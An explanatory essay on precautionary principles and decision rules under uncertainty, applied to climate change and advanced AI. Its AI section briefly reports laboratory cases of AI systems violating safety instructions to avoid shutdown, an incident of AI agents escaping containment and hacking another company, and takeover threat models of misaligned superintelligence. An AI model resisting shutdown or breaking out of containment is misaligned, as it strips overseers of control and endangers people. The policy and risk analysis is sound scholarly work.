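# Precautionary reasoning about uncertain technological risks: climate change, nuclear risk and advanced AI

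## What precautionary principles say and where they came from

A precautionary principle is a rule that lets or requires people to act against a serious threat before scientists have established that the threat is real. Such principles have spread through international environmental agreements since the 1980s, on subjects from the ozone layer to climate change, and people now also invoke them in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). They address a recurring problem for governments, which is that by the time a plausible and serious threat is proven, the harm may be unavoidable. For example, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators disregarded the chance that asbestos damaged the lungs because nobody had proved a causal connection, and when the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

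### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists distinguish three conditions under which people choose. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as a casino does. Under deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty, she can name the outcomes but has no reliable probabilities for them. Under ignorance, she cannot name all the possible outcomes. The engineers who put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators around 1930 were in this position, because nobody had considered that the chemicals might damage the ozone layer. Many real decisions fall between risk and deep uncertainty, because officials have a rough sense that one outcome is more likely than another but could not defend a specific probability.

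A regulator who lacks proof can make two errors: restricting something harmless (a false positive, or type I error) or permitting something harmful (a false negative, or type II error). For a given body of evidence, reducing the chance of one usually increases the chance of the other. Researchers mostly guard against false positives, because a false finding misleads later work while a missed one only slows it down. Several philosophers argue that regulators should instead give priority to avoiding false negatives, because wrongly believing that a poison is safe can be disastrous.

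The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm object that anyone who systematically discounts the evidence on one side will end up with distorted beliefs. The usual reply is that people can assume something while they wait for better evidence without believing it. Toxicologists already do this when they set a limit for humans by taking a dose that appears acceptable in animals and dividing it, usually by 100. They divide to leave a safety margin, not because they have found that people are a hundred times as sensitive as rats. This answers the worry about belief, but the margin still deprives people of some benefit whenever the substance turns out to be both useful and harmless.

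### The Rio and Wingspread texts

The most quoted precautionary text is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states must not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation.

A much smaller meeting produced a more demanding text. In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an advocacy group, convened 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in the United States. The statement in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established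 scientifically".

Both texts have the same structure, which the economist Alan Randall expresses as a formula: if evidence stronger than E points to a threat more serious than T, apply a remedy more potent than R. A fourth element is the strength of the command, meaning whether the text permits action, requires it, or only rules out an excuse for inaction.

| Part | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread statement |
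|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Harm to human health or the environment, with no minimum severity |
| State of knowledge | Full scientific certainty is lacking | Some causal links remain unproven |
| Response | Cost-effective measures, by states according to their capabilities | Precautionary measures, after study of all alternatives, including no action |
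| Strength of the command | Uncertainty is no excuse for delay | Governments, companies and individuals should act |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity |

Principle 15 rules out only one argument, that a lack of full scientific certainty justifies postponing action. A government can still claim to comply if it declines to act because the measure costs too much or the threat is too speculative. The Wingspread participants dropped the cost test and the requirement that the damage be serious. They also shifted the burden of proof to the proponent of an activity, who must show that it is safe before a decision is made. How heavy that burden is depends on the standard of proof. SEHN wrote that those responsible for an activity must vouch for its harmlessness, a requirement that few technologies could meet if it were taken literally. Most defenders ask only that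 the proponent show safety up to some threshold. They also argue that a company has a reason not to investigate its product if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise.

Neither text specifies the trigger, meaning the evidence or event that sets off a precautionary measure. Lack of full certainty cannot be the trigger on its own, because almost nothing is fully certain. Someone still has to decide how plausible a threat must be, and much of the later argument is about that decision.

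Commentators call texts like Principle 15 weak and texts like the Wingspread statement strong. Critics use this distinction to pose a dilemma, which the philosopher of science Daniel Steel sets out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. They argue that the weak version is true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. They argue that the strong version is incoherent, because regulations carry risks of their own, so the principle would forbid the steps it requires. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pressed this second objection hardest.

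The charge of triviality is the less convincing of the two. Officials did wait for proof about asbestos, so a rule against waiting forbids something they have actually done. The rule also limits how governments can make decisions. If uncertainty may not delay a decision, they need a method that works without probabilities, and standard cost-benefit analysis does not, because it multiplies each outcome by its likelihood. The charge of incoherence is harder to answer. A common defence is to set a minimum level of evidence below which the principle does not apply. Steel points out that this fails whenever the evidence for the precaution's own harmful side effects also meets that minimum.

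### From German law to the European Commission

The principle took legal form in West Germany, where environmental officials in the 1970s followed what they called the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. *Vorsorge* means both precaution and provision for the future. The federal clean-air law of 1974 required industrial plant operators to prevent harmful effects and, as a separate duty, to take precautions against them, in particular by installing up-to-date emission controls. This was partly a requirement for good engineering, and a regulator could enforce it without first showing that a particular plant had caused particular damage. Konrad von Moltke, who explained the German principle to a British royal commission in the 1980s, was later one of the 32 Wingspread participants.

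The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) traces international recognition of the principle to the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982. The Rio Declaration followed in 1992, as did a very similar clause in Article 3.3 of the UN climate convention. The Commission, the executive of the European Union, concluded that precaution had become a general principle of international law. It had an interest in this conclusion because Europe was defending its own food and health measures in trade disputes.

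Inside Europe the difficulty was vagueness. The treaty prescribed the principle for environmental policy and left it undefined, and in April 1999 the member governments asked for guidelines. The Commission's answer, in February 2000, begins with science. Officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and evaluate the evidence as completely as they can. Only if that evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain does the principle apply. Any measure must then meet six tests:

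- It is proportional to the level of protection that the authorities have chosen.
- It does not discriminate between comparable situations.
- It is consistent with measures already taken in similar fields.
- It rests on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting.
- It is open to review as the science develops.
- It can assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

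The guidelines allow a wide range of responses. A total ban may be disproportionate in one case and the only possible response in another, and sometimes the right answer is to take no binding measures. The Commission called the choice of an acceptable level of risk an "eminently political responsibility", acknowledging that the six tests cannot settle it.

The EU stopped well short of Wingspread on the burden of proof. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, explains that consumers must in most cases demonstrate that a product is dangerous. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions, because producers need approval before selling them. For other products, authorities may shift the burden to the producer only case by case.

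The Commission also treated precautionary measures as provisional, in line with world trade rules on food safety and animal and plant health. Those rules let a country act on incomplete evidence if it seeks better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The Commission interpreted this to mean that how long a measure lasts depends on scientific progress rather than a fixed deadline. A restriction can therefore last for decades if nobody does the research, which is why the sixth test matters.

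### Choosing by worst case, by regret or by expected value

So far "precautionary principle" has covered three kinds of instruction. It can be a procedure, such as the Wingspread demand for an open process that includes affected parties, or the Rio rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. It can be a standard of evidence, like the toxicologists' safety factor of 100. Or it can be a decision rule, which picks an option based on the possible outcomes of each. Disputes often confuse these. For example, a critic shows that precaution leads to absurd choices when used as a decision rule, and a defender replies that it was never meant to be one.

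Precaution can be formulated as a decision rule in at least two rival ways. Under maximin, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, she chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an outcome falls short of the best she could have had in the same circumstances. Neither rule uses probabilities, whereas expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

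In 1997, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised a case, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which the first two rules lead to different choices. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. The authorities can add iron acetate or do nothing. One scientific opinion is that the treatment will save the lake, which would otherwise die. A second is that the lake will recover with or without treatment, and a third is that it will die either way. The treatment would do some harm to land animals that drink the water. Suppose the death of the lake has a value of −12 and the harm to the animals a value of −5.

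| | Opinion 1: treatment saves the lake | Opinion 2: lake recovers anyway | Opinion 3: lake dies anyway | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 (regret 0) | −5 (regret 5) | −17 (regret 5) | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 (regret 7) | 0 (regret 0) | −12 (regret 0) | −12 | 7 |

Maximin compares −17 with −12 and leaves the lake alone. Minimax regret compares 5 with 7 and treats it.

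Comparing the options by expected value requires probabilities, and a reasonable disagreement about them can reverse the decision. Let *p* be the probability of opinion 1 and *q* that of opinion 3. Treatment is then worth −5 − 12*q*, and doing nothing is worth −12*p* − 12*q*. The *q* terms cancel, so treatment is better when *p* is above 5/12, or about 42 percent. If all three opinions are equally likely, treatment scores −9 and doing nothing scores −8, so the authorities should not treat. If opinion 1 has a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, treatment scores −8 and doing nothing scores −9, so they should treat.

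Changing the numbers shows what each rule is sensitive to. If the harm to the animals is only −1, minimax regret strongly favours treatment, with a maximum regret of 1 for treating the lake and 11 for not treating it. Expected value favours treatment if opinion 1 has a probability above one in twelve. Maximin still rejects it, because −13 is worse than −12. If the harm is again −5 but the third opinion is excluded as not credible, maximin favours treatment, since −5 is better than −12. Maximin's recommendation therefore depends almost entirely on which scenarios the decision-maker includes, and the rule doesn't help choose them.

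Hansson regards maximin as the truly precautionary rule because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case, and adding iron acetate could lead to a worse outcome than any that could follow from leaving the lake alone. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives weight to benefits forgone. They favour measures that are beneficial even if the feared harm never comes, such as climate policies that also reduce local environmental problems. The disagreement matters in practice because, as Steel observes, a principle meant to guide policy cannot be identical to two rules that contradict each other. Minimax regret is also harder to apply because it requires numbers that can be meaningfully subtracted, which are hard to obtain for a dead lake or a lost species. Maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst.

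### What people fear from advanced AI

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors, up to systems that exceed people at nearly all tasks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, described the main fears in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026. One is misuse, because AI may let novices carry out cyberattacks or dangerous biological work that once took expertise. The panel reported that AI is progressively lowering the expertise private groups need for biological weapons, but that the extent of the danger, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic, remain poorly understood. Another fear is loss of control over AI agents, systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision. The panel found no reliable method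 for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and it cited laboratory cases in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes, but it also called the potential benefits enormous, so regulating too little and regulating too much would both do serious harm. It said policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because the evidence they need may arrive too late to use.

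## The case for putting catastrophe first

One response to unproven threats is to put preventing catastrophe ahead of ordinary gains. In this argument, a catastrophe is an outcome so bad, and so hard to recover from, that ordinary gains cannot make up for risking it. Supporters accept that governments will sometimes give up real benefits to avoid a danger that never existed, because they think a society can recover from those losses but may not recover from a catastrophe.

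### When the worst case should decide

Maximin, which looks only at each option's worst outcome, works poorly in everyday life. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with a terrible job who receives an offer of a wonderful one in Chicago. She would have to fly there and the plane might crash, so maximin keeps her in New York. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued that the rule is nonetheless reasonable in a narrower class of cases. He adapted his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin to choose the principles of a just society. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four:

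- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

The New Yorker's case fails the first two conditions, because she can look up how often planes crash and she cares a great deal about the better job. Gardiner's everyday example of justified precaution is a homeowner who pays a small, certain insurance premium so that a fire cannot ruin her. The argument depends heavily on the second condition, which makes sense only if the guaranteed minimum is tolerable. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets this condition as a claim that some values are incommensurable, meaning that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them.

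Gardiner considers climate change a paradigm case. He thinks disputes about climate precautions are mostly about whether the conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) explains how the philosopher Henry Shue developed the argument further. Shue compares an ambitious policy, which brings net greenhouse gas emissions to zero soon, with an unambitious one, which risks the end of civilisation. Nobody knows how probable disaster is under the unambitious policy, but it is a realistic possibility and would be irreversible. The ambitious policy has costs that people can bear. Shue adds a moral point that does not arise for the homeowner, which is that delay exploits future generations, because the people who save money by delaying are not the people who would suffer. He has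 also proposed that a threat is realistic if scientists understand the mechanism of harm and can see the conditions for it accumulating.

Catriona McKinnon, another philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two possible mistakes. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", people pay for climate precautions that turn out to be pointless, and the money could have done good elsewhere. In "Methane Nightmare", they take no precautions and survival on Earth becomes very difficult or impossible. McKinnon holds that justice requires making the worst-off group as well off as possible, and that this duty extends across generations. Because the second mistake would leave its victims so much worse off than the first, she thinks the precautions are required even though nobody can say how likely the catastrophe is.

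Steigleder and his co-authors reject this approach to climate ethics, although they share the sense of urgency. Rawls could stipulate a single chooser and two well-defined options because he was constructing a thought experiment. Climate policy has many choosers, including elected governments that may lose office to opponents who would do nothing. The ambitious option is also poorly defined, because nobody knows in enough detail what a working, fully decarbonised global energy system would look like. Measures against warming may bring serious risks of their own, and somebody would then have to weigh the risks against each other, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. This is a strong objection to the claim that the guaranteed minimum is acceptable, but it doesn't undermine the conditional argument that people should take an acceptable safe option if one exists.

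Other philosophers question whether Gardiner has found the right conditions. Mariam Thalos, in *There is no core to precaution* (2009), denies that any single decision rule can capture precaution and points instead to the varied practices of navigators. Lara Buchak, in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), argues that precaution rests on risk-avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse scenarios even when the probabilities are known. If she is right, a reliable probability estimate does not by itself remove the case for precaution. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, however, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to accept the requirement that threats be realistic.

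### Steel's demand for proportionate precautions

Gardiner's conditions indicate when to take precautions but give little guidance on which ones to take. Daniel Steel's theory fills this gap with a requirement he calls proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that a version of the precautionary principle must not recommend against a precaution it also recommends. Efficiency means that officials should choose the least costly precaution that passes this test.

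Steel also proposes that officials choose a safety target, count any failure to meet it as harm, and adopt the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent recommendations. Suppose the target is to avoid mass deaths from disease, and one scientist's conjecture is enough evidence. Officials would have to ban a new type of vaccine because somebody conjectures a deadly side effect, but also promote it because somebody conjectures a pandemic that only this vaccine could stop. They should raise the standard until only one of these claims meets it, which is impossible if the evidence for both is equally good.

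Steel's positive argument is historical. He reasons that people who have repeatedly made one type of serious error should look for a corrective, and he finds many cases in which governments responded late to an emerging threat and serious, lasting harm followed. In the cases that critics describe as excessive precaution, he finds that governments had often imposed no regulation, or only mild and easily reversible measures, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. He attributes this pattern to politics, since delay is more likely than precaution when an influential party profits now and the harm is uncertain or distant. The historical record supports a general shift towards earlier action, but it cannot show that any particular new threat is real, and most of the cases concern pollutants and health hazards whose regulation cost relatively little.

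### Why ruin does not average out

In the 2014 paper *The Precautionary Principle*, Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors gave a mathematical reason for treating catastrophe differently. They argue that expected value misleads anyone who repeatedly faces "ruin", a loss from which there is no recovery, such as the extinction of humanity.

A simple gamble illustrates the problem. In each round, a player has a 99 percent chance of increasing her wealth by a tenth and a 1 percent chance of losing everything for good. Her expected wealth grows by 8.9 percent a round (0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089), and after 100 rounds it is about 5,000 times what she started with. But her chance of still having any money is then only about 37 percent (0.99^100), and after 500 rounds it is below 1 percent. The average keeps rising because the few players who survive become enormously rich. Averaging makes sense for an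 insurer with thousands of customers, because gains on some offset losses on others, but humanity has no other players whose gains could offset its extinction.

Taleb and his co-authors limit the precautionary principle to harm that can spread through a whole system and cannot be reversed. They consider ordinary risk management enough for local harms, including those from nuclear power if its use stays small enough to keep accidents local. They classify the risk from genetically modified crops as systemic, which many biologists dispute. They also place the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a potentially ruinous technology.

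The conclusion depends on the chance of ruin not shrinking towards zero as the rounds go on. If it starts at 1 percent and halves each round because people learn from experience, the total chance of ruin stays below 2 percent however long they play. Abstaining may not be safe either, because pandemics and asteroids can also ruin a civilisation. The argument is therefore strongest against a practice that people will repeat indefinitely without making it safer.

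### The case for prohibiting superintelligence

AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by computer scientists, argued that governments should not restrict people on the basis of controversial and unquantifiable fears. In September 2024, Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Governments already act on climate change and pandemics without precise probabilities. Tokson (2024) argued that when a new technology creates a more than trivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers should apply maximin and choose the policy with the best worst case, which for AI means regulating now.

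Two of Gardiner's conditions require Tokson to show that there is enough evidence to call the threat realistic but too little to give it a reliable probability. He supplies the evidence by dividing the extinction scenario into parts and finding a precedent for each. Computers already surpass people in narrow fields such as chess. Human agents and corporations often fail to serve the interests of those they work for, and some AI systems have done the same. Species have died out after more capable ones arrived, and the extinction rate has risen to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level since humans came to dominate the planet's ecosystems. Tokson suggests multiplying estimates for the parts to get a rough overall figure. His argument for maximin depends on that figure staying rough, because expected value could replace maximin if the figure were reliable.

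He supported modest measures. He called a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most capable models a small step in the right direction. Others have drawn a much stronger conclusion from similar fears. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. This applies the Wingspread rule on the burden of proof to a single technology, with a demanding standard of proof.

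The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long studied the dangers of advanced AI, supplies the most pessimistic premises. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. The argument has four steps:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, engineers can add computing power far more easily than evolution could enlarge the brain, and AI systems may speed up their own improvement.
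2. A superintelligent system is very likely to pursue goals.
3. The goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would be lethal.

Anyone who accepts all four steps does not need a precautionary principle, because an expected value calculation already counts heavily against building the system. The principle matters for people who find the steps plausible but not compelling. They must decide whether a realistic chance of extinction is enough to justify a ban.

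In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in June 2026, Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued that a superintelligent system would be an agent with its own objectives, whereas nuclear weapons remain tools in human hands. He wrote that no technical method for controlling such a system was in sight, because research on understanding and controlling AI was falling far behind growth in capabilities.

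By September Miotti could point to an incident that summer in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment and hacked into another company. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just called for "pacing" AI development, and Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that reaching superintelligence more slowly does nothing about the threat of extinction. He wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and prevent anyone else from building it by using their control over advanced chips. Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill along these lines on 8 September, and more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties soon backed a ban. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, also urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. In the US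 Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

The proposal is narrow, which may help it meet Gardiner's second condition. Miotti would let other AI development continue for science, defence and the economy, so the guaranteed minimum is a world that still gains a great deal from AI. It is debatable whether people would care little about the further gains from superintelligence. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti's June essay, argues that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. The same systems that could design a deadly virus could develop vaccines against it, and AI might also help with asteroids, runaway climate change or the collapse of electrical grids. This challenges the proposal's consistency,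 in Steel's sense, because a ban that removed the best protection against other catastrophes would itself be a catastrophic risk.

The reply succeeds only if such protection requires superintelligence. If less capable systems can design the vaccines, Miotti's ban passes the test. Much therefore depends on how capable a system must be before the ban applies, and his definition does not settle this. He describes superintelligence as autonomous AI that can outcompete humanity and that no human can control. Nearly everyone would want to ban such AI, but a regulator has to decide whether to ban a system before anyone knows whether people can control it.

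### Peterson's impossibility results

Even if the premises about AI are right, the precautionary principle itself may be flawed. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) that it conflicts with other requirements of rational choice.

His first result concerns the rule of preferring the option with the lower probability of catastrophe and being indifferent if the probabilities are equal. Suppose there are two possible accidents, both catastrophic, one killing 10,000 people and the other a million. Plan A has a 7 percent chance of the smaller accident and a 3 percent chance of the larger. Plan B has these chances reversed. Each plan has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, so the rule requires indifference. Yet Plan A is surely better, because it has the same total chance of catastrophe but a lower chance of the worse accident. A defender of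 the rule can avoid this contradiction by no longer requiring indifference and using the severity of the accidents to break the tie.

The second result is harder to avoid because Peterson weakened the precautionary rule until he thought no supporter could reject it. The weakened rule requires choosing the safer option when the other is sufficiently more likely to cause an equally bad catastrophe and neither probability is negligible. He combined this rule with what he called an Archimedean condition, which holds that if the ordinary prospects get worse, some non-negligible reduction in the chance of catastrophe exactly makes up for it.

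| | Catastrophe | Modest benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| Plan D | 2% | 9% | 89% |

Suppose that C and D balance in this way. The Archimedean condition then implies indifference between them, while the precautionary rule requires C if 2 percent counts as sufficiently more likely than 1 percent. Changing the numbers doesn't remove the problem, because the condition guarantees that some pair of options balances. Peterson concluded that the principle can guide beliefs but not decisions.

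In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) rejected Peterson's premises, especially the Archimedean condition. People who accept the precautionary principle, as Peterson describes it, think that some outcomes are too bad for any ordinary benefit to outweigh. Under the condition, no outcome is that bad, so it predictably conflicts with the principle. Boyer-Kassem also doubted that outcomes in general share a common scale, because he thought it may be unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against deaths in another.

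He also objected that Peterson assumes decision-makers can list the possible outcomes. Many defenders think the principle matters most when decision-makers cannot do this, as happened with chlorofluorocarbons and with the link between mad cow disease and a fatal human brain disease.

Boyer-Kassem's last objection was that Peterson's rule compares only the most likely fatal scenario for each option. For example, suppose there are two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. The first would kill the repair team in any of five scenarios, each with a probability of about 6 percent. The second would kill the team in one scenario, with a probability of 20 percent. Peterson's rule compares 6 percent with 20 percent and selects the first method, even though that method has about a 30 percent chance of killing the team.

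Peterson replied in 2017 that a similar theorem probably held for incommensurable values, but Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could prove it. Stewart (2025) proved one in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. He assumes only that a decision-maker can say which options in a given set are acceptable, even if she cannot rank every option or compare the likelihood of every pair of events. He also weakens the Archimedean condition so much that he doubts it still deserves the name. It now requires only that, for at least one pair of options, choosing the one with the substantially higher chance of catastrophe is acceptable. The two options must have the same possible outcomes, one of them catastrophic and none negligibly unlikely. These weaker assumptions still lead to a contradiction. Stewart's version of the rule covers options with a single catastrophic outcome and counts every scenario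 in which it occurs, so the repair team is no longer a counterexample.

Stewart's theorem shows that anyone who denies that such a pair exists must believe that no ordinary benefit, however large, ever makes a substantially higher and non-negligible chance of catastrophe acceptable. The theorem does not refute this position, but appealing to deep uncertainty or incommensurable values does not weaken the commitment. Boyer-Kassem's point about unknown outcomes still partly holds, although Stewart replies that he cannot see how the principle would have any interesting application without at least a provisional list of outcomes.

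Stewart also discusses a rule that allows both trade-offs and precaution. The decision-maker starts with a set of probability estimates that the evidence permits. She keeps only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one of these estimates, then chooses the one whose lowest expected value across the estimates is highest.

Suppose that restricting a technology is worth 0, that going ahead is worth 10 if all goes well, and that a catastrophe is worth −1,000. Going ahead then has an expected value of 10 − 1,010*p*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, so it is better than restriction when *p* is below about 1 percent. If the evidence permits any *p* from 0 to 10 percent, both options remain after the first step. The lowest expected value is −91 for going ahead and 0 for restriction, so the decision-maker restricts. If the evidence limits *p* to at most 0.5 percent,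 the first step eliminates restriction and she goes ahead. Precaution decides the matter only when the evidence doesn't settle which option has the higher expected value. People who want avoiding catastrophe to come first in every case will find this too weak.

### The lexical utility model

Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Steel reverse Stewart's order and apply precaution first. In their model, the decision-maker minimises the probability of catastrophe, then maximises ordinary expected utility among any options that tie. The model is called lexical because dictionaries order words in the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same.

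Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, states the model formally. It uses two utility functions. The first, *u*₁, is −1 if an outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The second, *u*₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. For an option *A* and possible states of the world *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

EU₁(*A*) = Σ *u*₁(*A*, *s*ᵢ) × *p*(*s*ᵢ | *A*) = −(probability of catastrophe under *A*)

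EU₂(*A*) = Σ *u*₂(*A*, *s*ᵢ) × *p*(*s*ᵢ | *A*)

Choose *B* over *A* if EU₁(*B*) is greater than EU₁(*A*), or if the two are equal and EU₂(*B*) is greater than EU₂(*A*).

| Option | Probability of catastrophe | EU₁ | EU₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 2% | −0.02 | 100 |
| Licensing | 1% | −0.01 | 55 |
| Strict quota | 1% | −0.01 | 40 |

The first step eliminates the option without restrictions, and the second selects licensing over the quota. If the ordinary benefits of having no restrictions rose from 100 to a million, the choice would still be licensing. Maximin cannot rank the options if the catastrophe is equally bad under each, because all three then have the same worst outcome. An expected value calculation requires a figure, *D*, for how bad the catastrophe is. Licensing is better than no restrictions when 55 − 0.01*D* exceeds 100 − 0.02*D*, which means *D* must be above 4,500.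 With the lexical model, the decision-maker does not have to defend such a figure.

The model also avoids the charge of incoherence, because it ranks options consistently and satisfies every axiom of standard expected utility theory except continuity. That axiom implies that people should accept some chance of any bad outcome if the chance of something better is high enough. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha, 2023) extends the model to several possible catastrophes. If these are equally bad and can occur together, the decision-maker minimises the expected number of them. For a "terminal" catastrophe such as human extinction, after which nothing else makes a difference, the decision-maker minimises its probability.

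To use the lexical model, a decision-maker still has to know which option has the lower probability of catastrophe and decide what counts as a catastrophe. The model cannot resolve the dispute over whether a ban on superintelligence would leave people exposed to pandemics, because that dispute is about which option has the lower probability. Deciding what counts as a catastrophe is partly an ethical problem. Boyer-Kassem and Duchene (2023) discuss rules that excluded men who have sex with men from donating blood because HIV is more common among them. They generalise the lexical model so that it can also treat a serious moral wrong, such as discrimination, as a catastrophe.

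### Stefánsson's trilemma

The philosopher Orri Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that even the smallest chance of catastrophe outweighs every possible ordinary benefit. He argues that the lexical model must have one of three unwelcome consequences.

The first problem is that the lexical rule is extremely sensitive to trivial differences. Suppose a government is deciding whether to lock down during an epidemic, and its threshold for catastrophe is 5,000 patients in intensive care. Every adviser predicts at most 4,999 without a lockdown, and the government judges that the economic gain from staying open is worth it. Then the least trustworthy expert arrives late and predicts 5,000, one more than the other advisers' maximum. He might be right, so under the lexical rule no economic gain, however large, can now justify staying open.

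The natural response is to make the threshold vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. This can lead to the second consequence, a cycle of choices. A government might start with a policy that puts 1,000 people in intensive care, which is clearly not a catastrophe. A policy that adds one patient and a large economic gain is better. After 9,000 such steps, each of which improves on the policy before it, 10,000 people are in intensive care. That is clearly a catastrophe, so the first policy is better than the final one. The government has no stable choice, because for every policy in the series there is another it prefers.

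The government could avoid the cycle by declaring that neither of two neighbouring policies in the vague zone is permissible. The third consequence is then paralysis, because the government has to adopt one of them.

A defender might reply that some catastrophes do not come in degrees. Stefánsson grants, for the sake of argument, that extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction, and extinction is what campaigners against superintelligence fear most. But the same trilemma arises with probabilities instead of patients. Before CERN started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, and Stefánsson thinks it was right to proceed, though he also thinks nobody could justifiably be 100 percent certain that the collider was safe. If running it raised the chance of extinction at all, the lexical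 rule required CERN to abandon it, whatever the scientific benefits.

Decision-makers could agree to ignore probabilities below some tiny threshold. If the threshold is exact, one more professor's dissent could push the estimate just above it and reverse the decision. If it is vague, a long series of small increases in risk, each with an attractive benefit, leads to the same cycle or paralysis as before.

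Stefánsson nevertheless accepts a practical defence of the model. Officials who face a possible catastrophe often lack the information for an expected utility calculation, and trying to work out exact figures may be futile. A simple rule that is wrong in theory may then be a good enough approximation and lead to better decisions, even in some extremely important cases. He also acknowledges that his examples depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as exact predictions of patient numbers. The approximation is most reliable where one option is clearly more dangerous and the ordinary benefits at stake are moderate, and least reliable where the difference in danger is minute and the benefits are very large.

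## The case for weighing risks on every side

Giving priority to preventing catastrophe makes most sense when the precaution itself is safe. Many lawyers and economists think it rarely is, because restricting a technology can leave people poorer, sicker or exposed to some other danger. They want officials to judge precautions, like any other policy, by all their likely consequences.

### Sunstein's paralysis argument

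In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein argued that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". A regulator who delays a new drug protects some patients from unknown side effects but leaves others with the disease the drug would have treated. If she must avoid every step that might cause harm, she can neither approve the drug nor delay it.

Sunstein argued that so many people find the precautionary principle helpful because they notice only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they worry about the harm a technology might do and overlook the benefits they would miss without it. Many assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human inventions. People worry more about hazards that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about less memorable ones, such as heat waves. They also picture a terrible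 outcome without asking how likely it is, and they miss the side effects of a regulation because they think about one problem at a time.

These habits can lead to too little precaution as well as too much. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2022) notes that people also tend to ignore small probabilities and events they have never experienced.

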